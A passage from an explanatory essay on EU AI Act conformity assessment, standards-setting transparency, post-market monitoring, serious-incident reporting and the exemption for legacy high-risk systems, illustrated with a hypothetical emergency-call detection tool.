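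The conflict of interest can affect an assessment even when the provider is honest. The provider of the call tool could truthfully report good results for the software and never study how dispatchers work with it. Such a study costs money, delays the release and is unlikely to improve a result that already looks good. An outside assessor would at least have no reason to avoid asking for one.

Article 43(6) of the Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses by delegated act, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

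### The breast implants that passed inspection

Outside assessment can fail too. In the best-known European case, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other implants.

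The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, it visited the manufacturer, PIP, eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel.

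The Court held that, under the law at the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. This rule is poor at catching fraud, because a company that hides the evidence also prevents the duty to act from arising. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

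The EU responded with tighter rules on notified bodies in 2013 and then with the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples. National and EU experts jointly assess the bodies before designation. Fewer bodies qualified under the reform, and manufacturers had to queue. In 2023, lawmakers extended the transition for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028.

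Annex VII of the AI Act contains only part of this reform. It provides for periodic audits and lets the notified body run further tests during them, but does not require unannounced visits. For software, the equivalent of an unannounced visit would be testing the version that customers are using, in case it differs from the one the provider submitted.

### Who pays the inspector?

Providers choose their notified body and pay its fees. The Act requires the body to be independent and to have no financial interest in the system, but the body still has a commercial reason to keep its clients.

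In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much such an arrangement can matter. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

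European certifiers work under different laws, and many have a reputation to protect, so the size of the effect may be different in Europe. The experiment also changed several things at once, so its results don't show which mattered most. But the AI Act leaves the provider to choose and pay its assessor, and some assessments would be easier to repeat for AI than for smoke, because a second body could run the same software on the same test cases.

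### The evidence behind CE-marked radiology software

Software that analyses medical images is the closest precedent for AI assessment, because hundreds of these products have gone through the EU's medical device procedures. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues searched for published evidence on 100 CE-marked products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues updated the review in 2025.

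| | 2021 review | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| CE-marked products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Papers found | 237 | 639 |
| Products with evidence beyond technical performance and accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |

The fourth row matters most for validation. It counts products with at least one study of the software's effect on, for example, doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. In the update, more than two thirds of the products still had no such study. Accuracy alone is not enough. In the Copenhagen trial, an accurate model did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests.

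The reviews are an imperfect test of notified bodies, because a manufacturer may have shown its assessor unpublished studies, and the makers of low-risk software could certify themselves under the older device rules. The improvement between the reviews coincided with stricter rules, but a maturing market could explain it just as well. The figures do show that a CE marking has not meant that buyers could read independent evidence of a benefit.

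There is hardly any evidence on how well the AI Act's own procedures work. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* applies an assessment method to Scania's software for detecting cyberattacks but does not measure how many faults the method misses. In 2025, Spain selected twelve high-risk systems for an early regulatory sandbox, whose main public output has been guides for providers. Lithuania has also started pilots, according to the Future of Life Institute. A sandbox would be more informative if its operators planted known defects in a few systems and counted how many the provider and an outside assessor each found.

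### Who writes the standards?

A provider that assesses itself will usually rely on harmonised standards, which private organisations write, once they exist. If a standard requires too little testing, the provider can follow it, confirm its own compliance and be presumed to have obeyed the law. The Commission's review of the standard before citing it is then the main public check on the standard before systems reach the market. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected in 2021 that standards bodies would do much of the Act's real rule-making.

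Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts on CEN and CENELEC's AI committee work for, and to be able to read minutes and working documents. It also wanted consultants to name their clients and the committee to have a better balance of interests.

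Even the make-up of the committee is in dispute. The campaign group identified 143 participants and classed more than half as corporate representatives or consultants, with 16 per cent from academia and 9 per cent from civil society. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of experts above 200 and acknowledged that industry was the majority. A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

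The later figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many experts replied or whether the "independent" category includes independent consultants. Publishing the experts' affiliations would settle much of this disagreement.

Industry does not hold every important post. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for the risk management standard, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The EU also funds consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to take part in standardisation. Still, such organisations told the Commission that they find it hard to contribute because the process is long and taking part is expensive.

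In an answer that the European Commission attached to its reply, CEN and CENELEC cite an internal rule that working documents should stay within the organisations involved. They point to the public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment on a finished draft through its national standards body. They also say they have done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that has about 500 subscribers.

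The enquiry is a real opportunity to object, but it comes after the experts have made most of their choices. The answer also describes a formal vote after the enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC's measure to speed up the AI standards lets successful drafts skip that vote.

In March 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, even though they are under copyright (Euronews, 2024). The Commission also argued that this applies only once the Official Journal has cited a standard, because a draft has no legal effect. It concluded that the ruling could not establish an overriding public interest in minutes or drafts, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

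European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on such documents. The ruling therefore neither requires nor rules out their disclosure. The commercial argument against disclosure is also stronger for drafts than for a list of who attended a meeting, because drafts resemble the standards that these organisations sell.

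The Commission also rejected copying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a declaration would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. That is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but not to keep them secret, because engineers can contribute just as much when the public knows who employs them.

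The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings, and in February 2025 they examined all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Parliament and the member states can also object to a standard after it has been cited.

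Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced that she had asked the Commission to press for more transparency. She supervises EU institutions, not private organisations, so she could only suggest how the Commission might encourage the standards bodies to open up. Any change will come too late for the German comment period on the draft risk management standard, which had closed two weeks before her decision.

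## What happens when new failures appear in use?

Some failures of a high-risk system will appear only after release, however carefully a provider or notified body assesses it. The AI Act therefore requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider keeps collecting and reviewing experience with the system, and gives authorities powers to act on problems that are found.

### From the log to the risk assessment

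Monitoring starts with the log of events that Article 12 requires. In the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for the emergency-call tool, because some changes in its performance show up only over a year.

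The deployer must monitor the system according to its instructions for use and pass relevant information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the system.

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before release. The Commission was due to impose a binding template for the plan by February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit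 monitoring to their own organisation. However, this will make it harder for authorities to compare results across providers.

The provider feeds the findings back into its risk assessment under Article 9. Suppose a dispatcher reports the first call from a smartwatch, and the watch's recorded message misleads the tool. The provider would add the hazard to its table, search the logs for similar calls to estimate how common they are, choose a control and test it. It would then have to reassess the overall residual risk.

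The start date for these duties is unclear. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting, and the amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 to 82. But it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and until they apply, there are arguably no systems for the monitoring and reporting duties to cover.

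### What monitoring can detect

Suppose the provider had released the first version of the call tool, and 60 arrests a year, or five a month, went unrecognised among second-language callers. The monthly count would vary by chance, roughly following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If the provider investigated whenever the count reached 10, it would have a false alarm in about 3 per cent of months, or about once every two and a half years.

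If the true rate then doubles to ten a month, the alarm has only a 54 per cent chance of going off in any given month, and a 21 per cent chance of failing to go off two months in a row. Lowering the threshold to 8 would raise the monthly chance of detection to 78 per cent, but the false alarm rate would rise to 13 per cent.

A better tool is harder to monitor because it produces fewer failures to count. With the redesigned version, the provider expects 32 unrecognised arrests a year in this group. If that number rose to 48, the tool would be no better for these callers than having no tool. An alarm set at seven unrecognised arrests a month would go off falsely in 2 per cent of months and would detect this rise in only 11 per cent of months. An alarm set at 43 a year would have a 78 per cent chance of detecting it, but only after a full year.

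These figures assume that the provider learns of every unrecognised arrest. The log shows only a call without an alert, and the dispatcher may have recorded the arrest as a fainting fit. Somebody has to compare the calls with hospital records or a cardiac arrest register, as the researchers did in Copenhagen. If the provider gets such records for only half the patients, a doubling of unrecognised arrests from five to ten a month will look like a rise from 2.5 to five, and the alarm, set at 10, will go off in only 3 per cent of months.

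False alerts are much easier to see, because the dispatcher soon finds out that the patient is awake. A provider that relies on the errors it can see will therefore be tempted to make the tool less sensitive, which would reduce false alerts but increase missed cases. Employers that use a recruitment tool face a similar problem, since they never learn how well a rejected applicant would have worked.

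Alert counts cannot replace follow-up data, because chance variation can hide a rise in missed arrests. At a false alert rate of 2 per cent, the tool raises about 960 alerts a month, and that number varies by chance by about 60 in either direction. If the tool missed twice as many arrests among second-language callers, it would raise only about eight fewer alerts a month.

### How fast do models degrade?

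Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four common types of model on 32 data sets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. Quality declined over time in 91 per cent of the combinations of model and data set. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, so good performance in a system's first year is weak evidence of how it will perform in its third. These were experiments on historical data without retraining, so the result does not mean that 91 per cent of systems in use are getting worse.

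A system's performance score can also stay steady while its input data changes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore and colleagues examined several kinds of change, including the appearance of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They found that monitoring performance alone was not a good way to detect such drift, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images. The provider of the call tool should therefore also track the tool's inputs, for example by recording how often speech recognition has low confidence in each language group.

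### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened, or to the AI Office if that office supervises the system. The incident must have led "directly or indirectly" to one of the harms below.

| Harm | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
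| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. Each period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. These limits are maximums, and the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

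Industry has criticised many of the terms in the definition of a serious incident as vague or undefined, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and the Commission's guidance is meant to clarify them. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft guidance counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. A missed cardiac arrest that ends in death could therefore qualify even if the software worked as specified.

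The guidance was due by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's page has a draft with a reporting template, and the consultation on it closed on 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause. A provider that retrains its model every night should therefore save each version, because retraining may otherwise overwrite the one that failed. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

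If the call tool is also a medical device, the provider reports deaths and injuries under the device rules and reports only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. Evidence that second-language callers die more often could then end up in two files, one about deaths and one about discrimination.

A more basic limitation is that Article 73 deals with individual incidents, while some harm is visible only in statistics. The first version of the tool causes dispatchers to miss at least 12 cardiac arrests a year among second-language callers that they would otherwise have caught. If recognition saves one patient in ten, the tool causes about one extra death a year, but nobody can tell which death it caused. The provider may therefore doubt the causal link in each case in good faith, even though comparing results with and without the tool shows fairly clearly how much harm it does overall.

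### How complete are such reports?

The United States has collected reports on medical devices for decades, but manufacturers send many of them late. Everhart and colleagues examined over 4 million reports about devices of all kinds for *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). Manufacturers had sent 71 per cent of them within the 30-day limit and 9 per cent more than 180 days after learning of the event.

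*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) concluded that the same reporting system was insufficient for assessing the safety of devices with AI. Of the roughly 950 devices studied, a handful accounted for nearly all the reports. Some of the others may have caused no harm, but it is unlikely that so many had nothing to report.

In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 93 per cent concerned problems with the device itself and 7 per cent concerned problems with how people used it, but the problems of use were about four times as likely to involve harm. If a dispatcher is wrongly reassured because the tool raises no alert, that is a problem of use, and the dispatcher is unlikely to report it because nothing appeared to go wrong.

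### Correcting, withdrawing and recalling a system

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, without waiting for an order. Withdrawal stops further copies from reaching the market. A recall covers copies that deployers already have, and for software it can be as simple as switching the system off remotely.

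If an authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. Anyone who suspects an infringement can submit a complaint. If the authority finds a violation, it orders corrective action, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute.

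For products under Section A of Annex I, the product law's own procedure replaces this one where it offers equivalent protection.

### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

Article 82 applies when the evaluation finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. After consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to take all appropriate measures to remove that risk. The company must do so for every copy on the EU market. The Commission then reviews the national measure and decides whether it was justified.

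The smartwatch call shows why authorities need the power in Article 82. The provider may have searched carefully for hazards, followed every standard and met all its thresholds, and so may have done everything Article 9 requires for "reasonably foreseeable" risks. To order a change under Article 82, an authority only has to show that the tool is dangerous, whereas without that article it would first have to show that the provider had been careless.

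Under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose and foreseeable use. Every call tool misses some arrests, so residual risk alone does not mean that a tool presents a risk in this sense. But the authority now decides what is acceptable, as the provider did before release.

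How much room this leaves for Article 82 is debatable. A system with unacceptable residual risk arguably violates Article 9(5), in which case the ordinary procedure would apply. Article 82 is therefore most useful for failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and when the provider and the authority disagree about a risk that the provider assessed in good faith.

Under Article 82, a company may follow all the rules and still have to redesign its product. Providers can object that this weakens legal certainty, which is a real drawback, but the alternative would be to leave a known danger in place because the product complied with the rules. The Commission's review offers some protection against an overcautious authority, although Article 82 sets no deadline for it beyond "without undue delay". The larger practical problem is that the authority must first learn of the danger, which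 could take a long time, judging by the monitoring figures.

### When does a change require a new assessment?

Fixing a failure changes the system, so the original assessment may no longer cover it. A new assessment is required if the fix is a substantial modification, which is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. One example in the recitals is a change of operating system or software architecture.

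Planned changes are exempt, but the provider must describe them and their effect on performance in the instructions for use. For systems that learn in use, Article 15 also requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The call tool could easily develop such a loop if the provider retrained it on dispatchers' records. Every arrest that both the tool and the dispatcher missed would enter the training data as a harmless call, and the tool would learn to miss more of them.

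Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats the rule as a version of the old philosophical question of when a thing that changes remains the same thing. His example is a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

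Ferrario argues that a system remains the same as long as its function, the requirements that define its proper functioning, and the level at which it meets them all stay the same. The fairness constraints and explanations altered the requirements, so on this view the hospital has a new system unless the provider planned those changes. To keep tiny fluctuations from counting, he suggests dividing performance into a few broad levels and considering a new assessment when the system moves from one level to another.

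The legal rule is hard to apply to gradual drift. Suppose the redesigned call tool misses 16 per cent of second-language arrests at release, the limit is 20 per cent, and each monthly retraining adds half a percentage point. Only about 33 such arrests occur each month, far too few to reveal a difference between one version and the next. After a year the tool misses 22 per cent. The provider will notice only if it combines many months of data and compares them with the original assessment instead of the previous version. The legal definition refers to the *initial* assessment, which supports that comparison but doesn't require it.

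If the callers change but the provider never retrains the tool, the miss rate could rise just as far, but this would not count as a substantial modification because nobody has changed the system. The duties to monitor and correct would still apply, but not the duty to reassess. Ferrario's criterion would cover both kinds of drift once performance fell to a lower level.

A single large update can produce the opposite result. Suppose the provider replaces the whole model with one of a different design that scores about the same on every test. This is still the same system by Ferrario's criterion, but under the Act it probably needs a new assessment unless the provider had planned the replacement. The Act's approach is safer here because two models with equal scores can fail on different calls, and the old evidence provides little information about the new model's rare failures.

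Ferrario also proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one overall level, so that a temporary decline in one quality can be tolerable while the others stay high. He argues that separate limits would trigger too many reassessments. But like an average across rights, an overall level can hide a serious harm to one group. His levels would work better if the provider applied them separately to each requirement and each group. He has not tested this conceptual proposal on a real system.

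Much depends on how broadly a provider may word its plans. A plan to "retrain the model regularly" would cover almost anything. An assessor can examine a more specific plan, such as one to retrain monthly on data checked against hospital records and release a version only if no group's miss rate exceeds its limit. Ferrario doubts that providers can anticipate every permissible change, particularly for systems built on generative AI. He also warns that vague rules encourage providers to avoid reassessment.

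### The exemption for systems already on the market

Many systems will never have had an initial assessment. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems released before the high-risk rules take effect only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a call tool for a public emergency service, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A recruitment tool for private employers has no such deadline.

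The exemption covers a type and model, not just individual copies. According to an EU recital, once a provider has lawfully released one unit before the date, it may keep selling others of the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. A company could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and its thousandth in 2035 without needing a conformity assessment under the Act for either.

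There are good reasons for some exemption. The providers released these systems lawfully, the standards they would need are late, and a sudden duty to comply could force employers or hospitals to switch off tools that work well. The recital also gives companies a clear test, because only the release date of the first unit matters. The exemption may also not last long for software that providers update often.

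The main objection to the exemption is that it rewards providers for leaving old systems unchanged. A provider that discovers a serious weakness may hesitate to redesign the system, because a significant change makes it subject to all the Act's requirements at once. An unchanged model can also keep its exemption while its performance steadily declines as the people and data around it change.

The exemption also covers more than the assessment before release. Under Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to the operators of these systems only after a significant change, except for the banned practices in Article 5. Read literally, this means their providers have no duty under the Act to monitor them or report serious incidents, and authorities cannot use Article 82 against them. Other laws, such as those on data protection, discrimination and product safety, still apply. A fixed end date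 for the exemption of private systems, like the one for public authorities, would have met most of these objections. Applying the duty to report serious incidents from the start would have done so too, since reporting an incident does not require redesigning the system.
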